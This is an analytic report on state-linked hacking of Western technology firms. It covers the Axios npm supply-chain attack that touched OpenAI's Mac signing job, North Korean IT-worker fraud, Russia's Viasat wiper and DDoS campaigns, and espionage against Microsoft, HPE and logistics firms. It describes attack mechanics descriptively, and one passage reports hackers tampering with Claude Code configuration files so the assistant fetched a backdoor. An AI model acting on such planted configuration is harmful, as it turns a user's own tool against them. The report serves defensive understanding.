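The attackers added plain-crypto-js to the list of other packages that Axios needs, which npm fetches automatically. They didn't change Axios's own code, and it kept working normally. npm also lets a package run a script as soon as it is installed. The script in plain-crypto-js contacted the attackers' server, downloaded a backdoor made for Mac, Windows or Linux, and then tried to delete the evidence. The backdoor checked in with the server every 60 seconds and could list files, run commands and install more malware.

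Many projects accept new versions of a package automatically, so nobody at an affected company had to click on anything.

### What happened at OpenAI

One of the computers that downloaded Axios 1.14.1 was running an automated OpenAI job that signs the company's Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (10 April 2026) reports that the job had access to the certificate for ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas and two versions of the coding tool Codex. Macs use the certificate to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The job could also use OpenAI's credentials for notarisation, Apple's check of an application before distribution. A thief with both the certificate and the credentials could have made malware that passed as ChatGPT.

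OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, mainly because of when the malware ran, when the job loaded the certificate and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the malware had little or no chance to read the certificate, but OpenAI's post gives no timestamps, so outsiders cannot check. OpenAI also reviewed everything notarised with the old credentials and found nothing unexpected. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data, its systems or its intellectual property, or altered its software.

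OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics firm, replaced the certificate, rebuilt its Mac applications and worked with Apple to block any new notarisation under the old one. Users had until 8 May to update. OpenAI waited until then to fully revoke the old certificate, because revoking it at once could have stopped people from installing or opening its genuine applications. In the meantime, Macs would block newly made fakes by default.

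OpenAI blamed two faults in the job's configuration. The job referred to one of its components by a "floating tag", a label that can be moved to newer code, instead of naming one exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day minimum would have kept out a version that existed for less than three hours.

### Attribution

Google and Microsoft both blamed North Korea within about a day. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) attributed the attack, in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, to a group that Google calls UNC1069, which has been active since at least 2018 and is mainly after money. The backdoor was an upgraded version of one the group had used before, and it identified itself to the server with the same uncommon string. The attackers' server also had connections to a VPN node the group had used in earlier operations.

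Microsoft (2026) linked the account that created plain-crypto-js to the infrastructure of a group it calls Sapphire Sleet. Microsoft says this group overlaps with the one Google named. It describes Sapphire Sleet as a state group that mostly attacks cryptocurrency, venture capital and blockchain firms, chiefly to steal cryptocurrency but also related technology.

This attribution is fairly strong, because it rests on code and servers and not on the choice of victims or the timing.

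### Why this was opportunistic

The attackers chose and deceived the maintainer with great care, but as far as anyone knows, they did not single out OpenAI, the best-known victim. The malicious versions went to whoever installed or updated Axios during those three hours without a safeguard against brand-new packages. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reported that the security firm Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, and that Wiz, a cloud security company, saw the malicious code run in 3 percent of affected environments.

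An opportunistic break-in can still lead to a deliberate attack. The backdoor sent back each computer's name, its user's name and a list of running programs. The hackers might have recognised a machine at an AI company from these details, and could then have looked further. OpenAI found no evidence that they did, and early detection left the hackers little time.

The group needed no crisis to prompt the attack. It had been stealing money for years, and the maintainer recognised his own experience in an earlier Google report on the group's methods. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2026) that North Korean hackers have "deep experience" with supply-chain attacks and have historically used them to steal cryptocurrency. In the preceding weeks, another hacking group, TeamPCP, had also poisoned packages associated with several projects, including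 LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to AI models, and then turned to extortion.

The US Treasury sanctioned North Korean IT-worker networks on 12 March, 19 days before the attack and about five days before the hackers approached the maintainer. This timing is weak evidence that the sanctions prompted the attack, because the US sanctions North Korea so often. If it announced six evenly spaced rounds a year (an invented figure), an attack on a random day would have about a 31 percent chance of falling within 19 days after one. Nothing in the attack pointed to the sanctions either, since the hackers made no demand and tried to stay hidden.

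These operations have continued to involve AI software. In June 2026 Microsoft blamed Sapphire Sleet for a supply-chain attack on Mastra, an open-source framework for building AI applications (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Attributes Mastra AI Supply Chain Attack to North Korea*). In August Amazon linked a North Korean group to a surge in attacks on open-source software (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*).

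A campaign that Google described in November shows why this need not mean a new interest in AI companies. Reddy (2026) reported in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* that suspected North Korean hackers broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe and abused the victims' AI coding assistants to spread malware. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* identifies the group as UNC1069 and the assistant as Anthropic's Claude Code. The hackers changed Claude Code's configuration files so that it downloaded a backdoor. They were still after cryptocurrency, and Anthropic's product was a route into these firms because their programmers used it.

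### Remote IT workers

North Korea's remote IT workers get inside Western companies without hacking them. Accomplices in the United States often run "laptop farms", homes where they keep employers' laptops. The workers control these laptops from abroad so that they themselves appear to be in the United States. The schemes raised nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*.

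On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Agents had also raided more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. According to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026), prosecutors said the workers in the indictment had earned more than $3 million from about 70 American companies in 17 states. That is less than half a percent of the Treasury's figure for 2024 alone. The employers included health care, cybersecurity, retail and manufacturing firms, which suggests the workers will take a well-paid remote job at almost any kind of company.

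Technology companies offer many such jobs. *North Korea accounts for almost half of all attacks against tech industry* (Collins, 2026) is largely about these workers, so the share in its title may not show a campaign against the sector. If each fraudulent hire counts as an attack, the share partly reflects which companies are hiring programmers.

Besides earning wages, some North Korean IT workers have extorted their employers, stolen sensitive documents or helped with cryptocurrency thefts, according to Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*. The Treasury says that some have also planted malware to extract proprietary information. That access is a much bigger concern for a frontier developer than the lost wages, because its model weights and research are worth far more than a programmer's salary.

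## The 2022 invasion of Ukraine: which Western firms Russia disrupted and which it left alone

Russia mostly did not carry out the cyberattacks on Western infrastructure that Western governments had warned in early 2022 might come in response to sanctions and arms deliveries. The only large Western technology company whose service Russia is known to have seriously disrupted is Viasat, an American satellite operator whose network the Ukrainian military used. Microsoft, Google and SpaceX openly helped Ukraine but suffered much less.

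### What agencies expected and what happened

A month before the invasion, the US Department of Homeland Security made a good forecast in *Warning of Potential for Cyber Attacks Targeting the United States* (23 January 2022). Its analysts judged that Russia would consider a cyberattack on the United States if the American or NATO response threatened Russia's long-term security, but that its threshold for a disruptive or destructive attack "probably remains very high". Their main reason was that Russia had not launched such an attack over earlier sanctions or military aid to Ukraine.

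Official warnings then became more urgent. In February, CISA's "Shields Up" notice (reprinted in HSToday's *Shields Up*) reported no specific credible threat to the United States but told every organisation to prepare. The White House fact sheet *Act Now to Protect Against Potential Cyberattacks* (21 March 2022) cited "evolving intelligence" that Russia might be exploring options for cyberattacks, and recalled the Biden administration's earlier warnings that Russia could attack in response to sanctions. President Biden called cyberattacks one of the tools Putin was most likely to use, according to Brookings' *White House warns of possible Russian cyberattack*.

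Many experts were thinking of NotPetya, the destructive software that Sandworm released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread by itself between networks and caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide.

The predictions of heavy attacks were right for Ukraine. Google's *Fog of War* (2023) reports that the company's security teams found more destructive cyberattacks there in the first four months of 2022 than in the previous eight years. But the new wipers did not spread as NotPetya had. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) counts 48 Ukrainian agencies and businesses among the victims and describes Russia as careful to confine its wipers to particular networks inside the country. Google saw no surge of attacks on critical infrastructure outside Ukraine.

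The best European count comes from CERT-EU, the emergency team that protects the EU's own institutions. Its report *Russia's War on Ukraine* (2023) analyses 806 war-related attacks from January 2022 to early February 2023. CERT-EU knew of no war-related wiper attack aimed at an organisation in an EU country.

Some attacks also hit companies outside Ukraine. *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (Sherman, 2025) lists a wiper attack on Ukrainian government contractors in Latvia and Lithuania on the day before the invasion. In October 2022, ransomware called Prestige hit transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland, and Microsoft blamed a group that overlaps with Sandworm. Neither attack looks like general punishment of the West, because the contractors worked for Ukraine's government and much of the aid to Ukraine was coming through Poland.

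### The Viasat attack, 24 February 2022

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides internet access to Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat, a California company, completed its purchase of the satellite and its broadband business from the French operator Eutelsat in April 2021. Skylogic, a Eutelsat subsidiary in Italy, was still running the ground network for Viasat when the war began.

The attackers came in through a VPN in Turin that administrators used to reach the network. Early in the evening of 23 February they tried several times to log in and failed, but hours later they found a credential that worked, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. From there they reached the servers that managed customers' modems and could see how many were online. They then got into a server that delivered software updates and used it to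 send AcidRain, a wiper that erased the modems' memory. It disabled 40,000 to 45,000 modems, more than a third of those on the network.

A second attack made the damage harder to repair. A modem that loses its connection must send a request to rejoin the network. The attackers sent Viasat's servers more than 100,000 of these requests in five minutes, so the servers stopped responding to genuine modems. When Viasat blocked the malicious requests, the attackers tried to keep specific terminals offline. The malicious requests continued for several weeks.

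Viasat's explanation of the attack has changed. Its *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (March 2022) blamed a misconfigured VPN, described the destructive instructions as legitimate management commands, and did not mention a wiper. Ruben Santamarta, an independent researcher, then took apart one of the dead modems and concluded that a wiper had destroyed its contents, as the journalist Valentino reported in *Aerospace America*. By August 2023, Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, was describing the wiper in public. He also said the company had considered whether an insider helped the attackers and still did not know how they got access to the VPN, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*.

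### Why Viasat, and who else it hurt

Russia almost certainly attacked Viasat's network for its Ukrainian users, not its American owner. The attack came about an hour before the invasion, and Britain believed the Ukrainian military was the primary target (ABC17 News, *US and European allies blame Russia for cyberattack on satellite provider*). US Secretary of State Blinken said it was meant to disrupt Ukrainian command and control (*Attribution of Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activity Against Ukraine*, 2022). A European-owned network with the same users would have been just as useful to attack, and Viasat had owned this one for less than a year. Gregory Falco, who co-wrote a Johns Hopkins study of the hack, wondered whether the handover to Viasat had made the network a tempting target.

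Most victims were outside Ukraine. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. The German company Enercon reported losing remote access to 5,800 wind turbines, though CERT-EU puts the number at about 3,000. Colaluca said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on its service. By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

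CERT-EU thinks the turbine outage was probably collateral damage. The Danish government concluded that Russia knew about the destructive effects beyond Ukraine, according to the Danish Ministry of Defence's *Russia behind destructive cyberattack against satellite equipment*. Both could be right, since Russia may have had no interest in German wind power but still accepted the damage in order to cut off Ukrainian users.

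It is much less clear how much the attack helped the invasion. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first called it "a really huge loss in communications". Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, points out that Zhora later said there was no information that it had worsened communications within the military. Ukraine had reasons to play down its losses, so the second statement is not conclusive.

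On 10 May 2022 the EU, the United States, Britain and other allies publicly blamed Russia for the 24 February satellite attack. It was the first time the EU had attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state, according to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022). Bateman attributes the attack to Russian military intelligence. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out any offensive cyber operations.

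Kristina Walter of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, later said that the attribution had led to new sanctions on Russia that week, although governments did not explicitly link the sanctions to the hack. In this case the sanctions followed the attack. She also said that the NSA had expected Russia to target defence contractors and was surprised by an attack on a satellite internet provider that sold household broadband.

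### More phishing, but from when?

Google has the best figures on phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or installing malware. From 2020 to 2022, Russian phishing rose by 250 percent against users in Ukraine and by over 300 percent against users in NATO countries.

Google attributes the 2022 activity against NATO countries mainly to a Belarusian state group that works closely with Russia and concentrated on Poland and Lithuania. The comparison with 2020 doesn't show when the increase began, but Google dates it to 2021, when Russia was preparing for war. Over 11 days in September and October 2021, the GRU's Unit 26165 sent phishing emails to more than 14,000 people around the world. The phishing and the invasion were probably parts of the same plan, and sanctions that came months later cannot explain the early attacks.

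Microsoft found a similar Russian interest in Ukraine's allies. By June 2022 it had detected Russian attempts to break into 128 organisations in 42 countries outside Ukraine, most often in the United States. The attackers gave priority to governments but also targeted IT companies. About 29 percent of the attempts succeeded, and a quarter of the successful ones led to confirmed data theft. Microsoft thought these figures probably understated Russia's success.

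### Did Russia attack companies for helping Ukraine?

Western technology firms were unusually open about taking Ukraine's side. Ukrainian law barred the government from keeping its data in the public cloud until parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before the invasion. Microsoft provided $107 million of free services to help move the data of 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and companies to data centres across Europe. Google gave the government 50,000 licences for its office software and protected official websites against DDoS attacks. SpaceX supplied terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service, which Ukraine's military came to rely on.

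Russia attacked the services these companies provided in Ukraine. Its hackers launched wipers against networks that Microsoft was defending and phished Google's users. Starlink faced jamming, in which a transmitter broadcasts radio noise to drown out the satellite signal. SpaceNews reported that SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on 10 May 2022 that Starlink had resisted Russian jamming and hacking but that "they're ramping up their efforts". He did not say whether the hackers had targeted terminals in Ukraine or SpaceX's own computers.

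The jamming has continued on and off. Ukrainian forces began to suffer Starlink outages in May 2024 and blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to *Russia and China are threatening SpaceX's Starlink satellite constellation, new report finds*. In 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian defence adviser, reported renewed jamming after Ukraine started striking Russian supply lines, according to the Odessa Journal. Russia's military is jamming Starlink at the front in response to Ukraine's military use of the service.

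Attacks on the companies themselves were rarer and weaker. The clearest example of retaliation is a DDoS attack on Starlink that the pro-Russian group Killnet claimed in November 2022. Killnet also claimed attacks on the websites of the White House and the Prince of Wales. The aim was to punish supporters of Ukraine, according to Urgent Communications' *Killnet gloats about DDoS attacks downing Starlink, White House*. Researchers at the security firm Trustwave found Starlink customers complaining on Reddit that day that they could not log in. This supports the claim of a disruption, but a login problem is much less serious than Ukraine's army losing its connection.

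No destructive Russian attack on Microsoft, Google or SpaceX themselves is publicly known. Russian spies broke into Microsoft to collect information. Anonymous Sudan, which knocked Microsoft services offline in 2023, was not a Russian group.

A Turkish drone maker is a closer parallel to Viasat, because it also sold something that Ukrainian forces were using in battle. Google reports that Sandworm targeted the company in 2022 and that Russia later disabled its drones. Microsoft's cloud was arguably just as important to the Ukrainian state, but its location may have protected it. Russia targeted a government data centre in Ukraine with a missile early in the war, whereas Microsoft's data centres were in other European countries, many of which belong to NATO.

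### Killnet, NoName057(16) and their volunteers

Most of the visible retaliation against the West has been DDoS attacks by hacktivists. Killnet, the best-known group in 2022, attacked a Latvian government website in March, eight Polish airport websites in April and the website of the US Congress in July. NoName057(16) has lasted longer, partly because it made taking part easy.

The group recruits on social media and the messaging app Telegram. A volunteer installs a program called DDoSia and gets a personal identification code. The program then fetches the current list of targets from one of the group's servers and starts sending them traffic. The group replaces these servers often. Volunteers do not need to know how to hack, and they do not have to choose the targets.

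DDoSia often sends requests to login pages, search boxes and password-reset forms, because a website has to do more work to answer them than to show its front page. Fairly few of these requests can take down a small company's site.

Like Hakmeh and colleagues, CERT-EU linked the timing of hacktivist attacks to political decisions such as sanctions and military aid. The choice of target is sometimes stronger evidence of a political motive than the timing. In January 2023, hacktivists attacked the website of a small British charity on the day it was selling Banksy prints to raise money for Ukraine.

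Elections have also triggered attacks. *What the Recent DDoSIA Campaigns in Denmark Tell Us*, by the Danish security firm CSIS (unrelated to the Washington think tank), describes attacks around Denmark's local elections in November 2025 and its general election in March 2026. The second campaign was broader, targeting ministries, courts, universities, energy companies and organisations in Greenland, whose sovereignty was an election issue. Around Easter the group moved on to airports, ticket sales, postal services and even small electrical firms. In early April it concentrated on banks and specialist energy companies.

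The attacks on electrical firms are hard to explain if every target was meant to send a political message. The Danish firm points out that small companies often have poor protection against DDoS attacks. NoName057(16) may have chosen Denmark as political retaliation and then looked for Danish websites that would be easy to take offline.

The damage has been slight. Avast, an antivirus company, counted about 1,400 attempted attacks by DDoSia users, of which 190 succeeded. The Danish firm saw no break-ins, stolen data or interference with voting in the 2026 campaigns. It still considers the campaigns strategically useful to Russia because an outage during an election attracts attention and can make people anxious. That is plausible, but the firm sells protection against such attacks and gives no evidence that Danes became more anxious or changed their views.

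Police have not stopped NoName057(16). In July 2025, European authorities disrupted more than 100 of its servers and made arrests in an operation called Eastwood, but the group was attacking Danish election targets four months later.

### Why didn't Russia do more?

Researchers have proposed many reasons why Russian cyberattacks achieved less than expected, and Sherman warns against settling on any one of them. But much of that debate is about Ukraine, and some of the reasons do not apply to the West. For example, Russia had little need to hack a Ukrainian power station it could hit with a missile. It could not fire missiles at Germany without starting a war with NATO, so one might have expected it to rely more on hacking there.

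Strong defence is the least convincing explanation for why Russia launched so few destructive attacks in the West. It clearly mattered in Ukraine, where Microsoft and others helped to detect wipers and moved data out of reach, though Bateman notes that technology companies have a commercial interest in saying so. But if Western defences had been stopping a wave of them, Google should have seen many failed attempts, and it saw no surge. By Microsoft's own count, Russian hackers also got into nearly three in ten of the foreign targets they tried, and most of them seem to have preferred spying to destruction.

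Russia's limited capacity explains more. Google found that Russia's first wave of wipers often used access that hackers had gained months earlier, and that they lost this access as victims cleaned up their networks. Replacing it takes time, and Bateman estimates that Russia could sustain a militarily useful pace of attacks for only a few weeks. But he adds that Russia maintained or increased its hacking outside Ukraine. It therefore had skilled people working on Western targets and chose to use them mostly for purposes other than destruction.

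That choice makes sense if spying was worth more than disruption. A wiper reveals the intruder and ends the access, while a hacker who stays hidden in a foreign ministry can keep reading about arms deliveries and sanctions plans. Bateman thinks intelligence collection was probably the main purpose of Russia's wartime hacking in Ukraine too, although he doubts that the army made good use of the intelligence. But this doesn't explain why Russia left alone companies whose secrets it didn't need. It could have disrupted a few supermarket chains without losing its access to ministries.

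Fear of escalation is the best explanation for that gap. DHS predicted it, and it fits the care Russia took to keep most wipers inside Ukraine. But almost no one outside the Kremlin can check this theory, and the Viasat attack shows that the fear had limits. Russia was willing to disrupt tens of thousands of users in Europe when it had a pressing military reason.

Those limits may also have changed. In February 2023 Google forecast with high confidence that disruptive and destructive attacks would increasingly reach NATO countries. Nothing on the scale Google seemed to expect followed until December 2025, when the FSB tried to sabotage Polish energy companies. If fear of NATO's reaction held Russia back in 2022, that fear had weakened by then, at least with regard to Poland.

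Russia may also have done more than anyone noticed. Bateman assumes that many operations went undetected but doubts that they were vastly more effective than the known ones. In Ukraine, investigators could mistake the effects of a cyberattack for those of a missile or an accident. A long power cut in a country at peace would be much harder to overlook, so undetected attacks are unlikely to explain why the expected destruction did not appear there. Preparations for an attack would be easier to miss, because intruders who are only waiting leave few signs. Before the invasion, DHS noted that Russia had repeatedly got into American infrastructure networks and might have been positioning itself for later attacks.

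## Russian spying on technology firms under war and sanctions, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 the GRU's hackers targeted Western companies that had information about what aid was moving to Ukraine, when and by which route. The war clearly changed the GRU's choice of targets. The war is a weaker explanation for the SVR's break-ins at Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, because the SVR was already attacking software companies before the invasion. Western officials say that sanctions have pushed Russia to steal more technology, but they have published little evidence, and much of it concerns smuggling rather than hacking.

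### Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise

In late November 2023, hackers began a password spray against Microsoft accounts, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts because many attempts on one account would usually lock it. One guess opened an old account on a test system. The account's permissions let the hackers read the email of some Microsoft employees, including senior leaders and cybersecurity and legal staff. They copied messages and attached documents.

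Microsoft detected the break-in on 12 January 2024 and announced it a week later. In the announcement, Microsoft (2024) blamed a Russian state group it calls Midnight Blizzard and reported that the hackers had first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, presumably to find out how much Microsoft knew about them. The Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), identified them as hackers from the SVR.

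In an update on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported that the hackers had used the stolen email to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. Some emails between Microsoft and its customers contained "secrets", usually meaning passwords and digital keys, and Microsoft warned those customers. It had found no evidence that the hackers had broken into the systems it runs for customers. According to CISA's *ED 24-02* (2024), an emergency directive issued in April, the hackers also took emails between Microsoft and US federal agencies.

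In January, Microsoft had seen no evidence that the hackers had reached its source code or its AI systems. Its March update reported that they had accessed source code, but did not describe the code or mention AI systems.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and networking equipment, disclosed a break-in by the same group five days after Microsoft did. Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-24 Hewlett Packard Enterprise Co Cybersecurity Incident* (2024) reproduces the company's filing with the US financial regulator. HPE learned in June 2023 that the hackers had copied a limited number of files from SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. It brought in outside experts and tried to remove the intruders. On 12 December it learned that they had also got into its email.

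HPE believes that the hackers had been copying data since May from a small percentage of its mailboxes, which belonged to staff in cybersecurity, sales and marketing, and other parts of the business. It is unclear from the filing whether the hackers kept their access after the June clean-up or HPE was slow to discover a theft that happened before it. HPE reports no material effect on its operations.

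### Does the war explain these break-ins?

There is a reasonable case that the war made at least Microsoft a more useful target for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft was helping to defend Ukrainian networks, so its security team's emails could have shown the SVR how much of Russia's hacking the company could see, which matters more in wartime. Microsoft's emails with US federal agencies might also have helped Russia spy on a government that was arming Ukraine.

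But the same hackers carried out a much larger operation before the war. In 2020 they hid malicious code in software from SolarWinds, an American company whose products help organisations manage their networks. The tampered software reached about 18,000 organisations, including Microsoft, according to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT group Midnight Blizzard hacked Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE)*. Software suppliers were attractive targets then because they have access to, or know a lot about, their customers' systems, a reason unrelated to Ukraine.

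The timing does not help settle the question. The HPE break-in began about 15 months after the invasion and the Microsoft one about 21 months after, but the West imposed new sanctions too often for either date to be strong evidence of a link to them.

Microsoft also reported that parts of the attack, such as the password sprays, grew as much as tenfold between January and February 2024. The hackers were probably hurrying to use what they had stolen, because Microsoft had just announced that it knew about them. Someone counting attacks could easily mistake the increase for a surge linked to the second anniversary of the invasion.

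The SVR would probably have tried to hack both companies even without a war. The war may have made their emails more valuable, but neither company has published enough about the stolen messages to show whether the hackers were mainly interested in Ukraine.

### The GRU follows the aid

The evidence is much better for the GRU's Unit 26165, the group that tapped cameras near ports and border crossings. In May 2025, 21 agencies from 11 countries described its wider campaign in NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025). They linked Russia's setbacks in the war to the unit's growing interest in companies that delivered aid. The unit targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, in sectors including ports, airports, shipping, air traffic management, defence and IT services.

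The hackers usually got into a first company by guessing passwords, sending employees to fake login pages, or exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Outlook that let them steal login data with a specially made calendar invitation. Once inside, they identified the transport coordinators, the security staff and the other companies that worked with the victim. They then exploited the trust between the first company and other transport companies it did business with to attack those companies too.

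The hackers were looking for accounts with access to train schedules and shipping manifests. These showed each shipment's sender, recipient, contents, route and container number, and the train, plane or ship carrying it. To keep collecting information, the hackers changed mailbox permissions and periodically checked the mailboxes for new messages. They left long gaps between thefts and used servers near the victim, so the traffic looked ordinary.

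The campaign fits the intelligence motive unusually well. Finding out what is in a container bound for the Ukrainian border is a wartime task, because aid was not shipped to Ukraine on this scale before the war.

The unit also seems to have chosen cameras for their location. In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 cameras that it tried to access, about 81 percent of the attempts were in Ukraine and another 18 percent were in four countries that border it: Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovakia. Less than 1 percent were anywhere else. If the hackers had taken whichever cameras were easiest to access, there should have been many more in large countries such as Germany and the United States. The sample may not be representative, but it would have to be very skewed to produce this pattern by accident.

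The unit changed its targets much more than its methods. The agencies describe the methods as a mix of techniques that were already public, and the password guessing resembled an earlier campaign by the same unit. The advisory doesn't include the number of attacks on transport companies before 2022, so readers can't use it to check the size of the increase the agencies describe.

It also does not fully explain why the hackers targeted technology companies. Some of these companies helped deliver aid. Others were probably useful because an IT contractor often holds administrator passwords for many customers, so one break-in could give access to several transport companies. This is an inference, because the advisory gives no example of the hackers moving from an IT supplier to its customer. The closest case is a manufacturer of components for railway control systems. The hackers gathered information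 about it, but the agencies could not confirm a break-in. Knowledge of those systems could have been useful for sabotage as well as spying.

None of this spying looks like punishment for helping Ukraine, because the hackers tried to stay hidden and a transport company with no political views would have been just as useful to them if it carried the right containers.

### Technology that Russia cannot buy

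In interviews published by the Associated Press on 30 May 2026, three senior European intelligence officials said that Russia had become more aggressive in stealing Western technology as sanctions squeezed its economy (Burrows, 2026, *Russian spies are more aggressively trying to steal Western technology*). The officials were Christoffer Wedelin of the Swedish Security Service, Juha Martelius, head of Finland's Security and Intelligence Service, and Kaupo Rosin, head of Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They described Russia's use of fake companies, hackers and recruited middlemen. The same week, Anne Keast-Butler, director of Britain's signals intelligence agency, publicly accused Russia of stealing technology from Britain and its allies.

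Wedelin said the Russians "really know what they need". Most of the items he and Martelius listed are physical goods, but hacking can only supply information.

| What the officials say Russia wants | What hackers could supply |
|---|---|
| Machine tools and factory equipment | Designs and manuals, but not the machines |
| Software updates for machine tools | The updates themselves |
| Research on weapons such as Sweden's Gripen fighter jet | The research, if they can reach the computers that hold it |
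| Civilian cameras and lasers to build into weapons | Designs that Russian factories would have to copy |

The software updates are the clearest example of something Russia could steal by hacking instead of buying. Sanctions may have cut a factory off from updates for a Western machine it already owns, and a stolen copy could work as well as a purchased one. Martelius said that Russia needs these updates, but the article does not report that hackers have stolen any.

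There is little public evidence on hacking in general. The only detailed case of technology acquisition in the article concerns smuggling rather than hacking. In May, Swedish police arrested two people on suspicion of violating sanctions in a case related to a Turkish company that has sent dozens of shipments of metalworking machines to Russia.

Wedelin's main example of a cyberattack was an attempt by Russia-linked hackers to "destroy" a Swedish power plant in 2025, which the plant's systems detected. He called the attack a "switch" in how Russia operates, because Sweden had previously seen mostly spying, scouting for possible attacks and cybercrime. Like the attack on Polish energy companies, it supports the view that Russia has become less cautious, but it isn't evidence of spying to obtain technology.

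An EU statement from July 2026, which EU4Armenia reproduced in part, accused the FSB's Centre 16 of spying on important French government bodies since 2010 and on the French defence industry in 2025. The dates suggest a possible move towards industry during the war, but the EU may have missed earlier attacks on industry or chosen not to publish them. The reproduced passage does not name the companies or describe what the hackers took.

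The officials may well have better evidence that they cannot publish without exposing their sources. They also have reasons to present sanctions as effective. Rosin argued that continued Western pressure could bring Russia to a financial crisis by the end of the year, and reports of desperate Russian spies support that argument.

Russia can also get many of these goods more easily by buying them. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, cites unnamed sources who say that more than 90 percent of the sanctioned technology reaching Russia comes through China. The figure is hard to check, and it covers only the technology that arrives. If it is roughly right, Russia still buys most of the sanctioned technology it gets. Hackers would then be most useful for getting what middlemen cannot sell, such as unpublished research.

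The warnings are consistent with Yoo and Lee's finding that countries under export sanctions spy more, but they add little independent evidence for it. They also provide little information about frontier AI developers, because the officials' published remarks mention quantum, space, marine and Arctic technology but not AI.

### Sanctions on the hackers

On 13 July 2026, after the attack on Polish energy companies, Britain and the EU also jointly imposed sanctions for the hacking itself. Britain listed 24 people and organisations. The EU listed nine people and four organisations, its largest cyber sanctions package so far according to *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. Stan (2026), in *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem*, reported that the EU also blamed Centre 16 for the work of Turla, a well-known espionage group.

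As well as intelligence officers, Britain sanctioned IMPULS, a company it says worked with the GRU's Unit 29155 to recruit hackers from Russian universities. It also sanctioned people behind Lumma Stealer, malware that criminals use to copy passwords and other data from infected computers. The UK government counted at least 2,100 British victims of the malware in six months and revealed that Russia had used passwords stolen this way for espionage around the world.

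As with the Axios attack, an opportunistic break-in can therefore enable a targeted one. Ordinary criminals could steal a technology company employee's password, and an intelligence service could use it months later.

On 16 November the EU listed another 30 people and two organisations, most of them linked to propaganda. The Brussels Times' *EU sanctions target Moscow-linked propaganda agency, hacker group* (2026) reports that 24 of the 30 people worked for the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that the EU accuses of running disinformation campaigns. According to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s FIMI and malicious cyber activities* (2026), only one organisation, the hacktivist group NoName057(16), was listed for cyberattacks, which targeted governments, critical infrastructure and private companies. (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference.)

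It is difficult to measure how Russia's hackers responded. On the day the EU listed NoName057(16), it also froze the assets of 113 people and organisations for financing the war and cleared the way for Ukraine to receive almost €8 billion, according to h.ua's *ЄС запровадив санкції щодо 113 фігурантів фінансування війни Росії* (2026). Nine days later, the EU restricted trade with 15 more organisations that support Russia's arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). If DDoS attacks rose in late November, any of these decisions could have caused the increase.

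Spying is even harder to measure so soon after the July sanctions. In Mandiant's 2025 espionage cases, the median time to detection was 122 days. At that rate, half of the break-ins that began on the day of the sanctions would have gone undetected until at least 12 November.

One group's response to public exposure is better documented. In May 2025, Google published a description of LOSTKEYS, malware used by Coldriver, a group that US authorities have linked to the FSB. Google did not see the group use LOSTKEYS again. Shields (2025), of Google's threat intelligence team, found that Coldriver was using new malware five days after the publication and deployed it more aggressively than any of its earlier malware. The exposure led the group to abandon a tool but did not stop it from operating. Coldriver may already have been developing the replacement, so the speed of the change does not show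 how much the exposure hurt the group.

### What sanctions on hackers can achieve

Before the July package, Gonzalo Saiz, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said that "sanctions will not deter all malicious cyber activity," according to Computer Weekly's *Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*. He thinks sanctions can raise the cost of an operation, complicate it and disrupt the services that hackers depend on, but rarely stop it outright. They work best alongside other measures, such as police operations and technical warnings.

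Sanctions affect these hackers mostly indirectly. British officials told RUSI that most of them have no assets in Britain and no plans to travel there, so asset freezes and entry bans do little to them personally. But a cryptocurrency exchange or a company that rents out servers may stop dealing with someone on a sanctions list. EU representatives said the EU uses its sanctions more to send a signal than to disrupt anyone.

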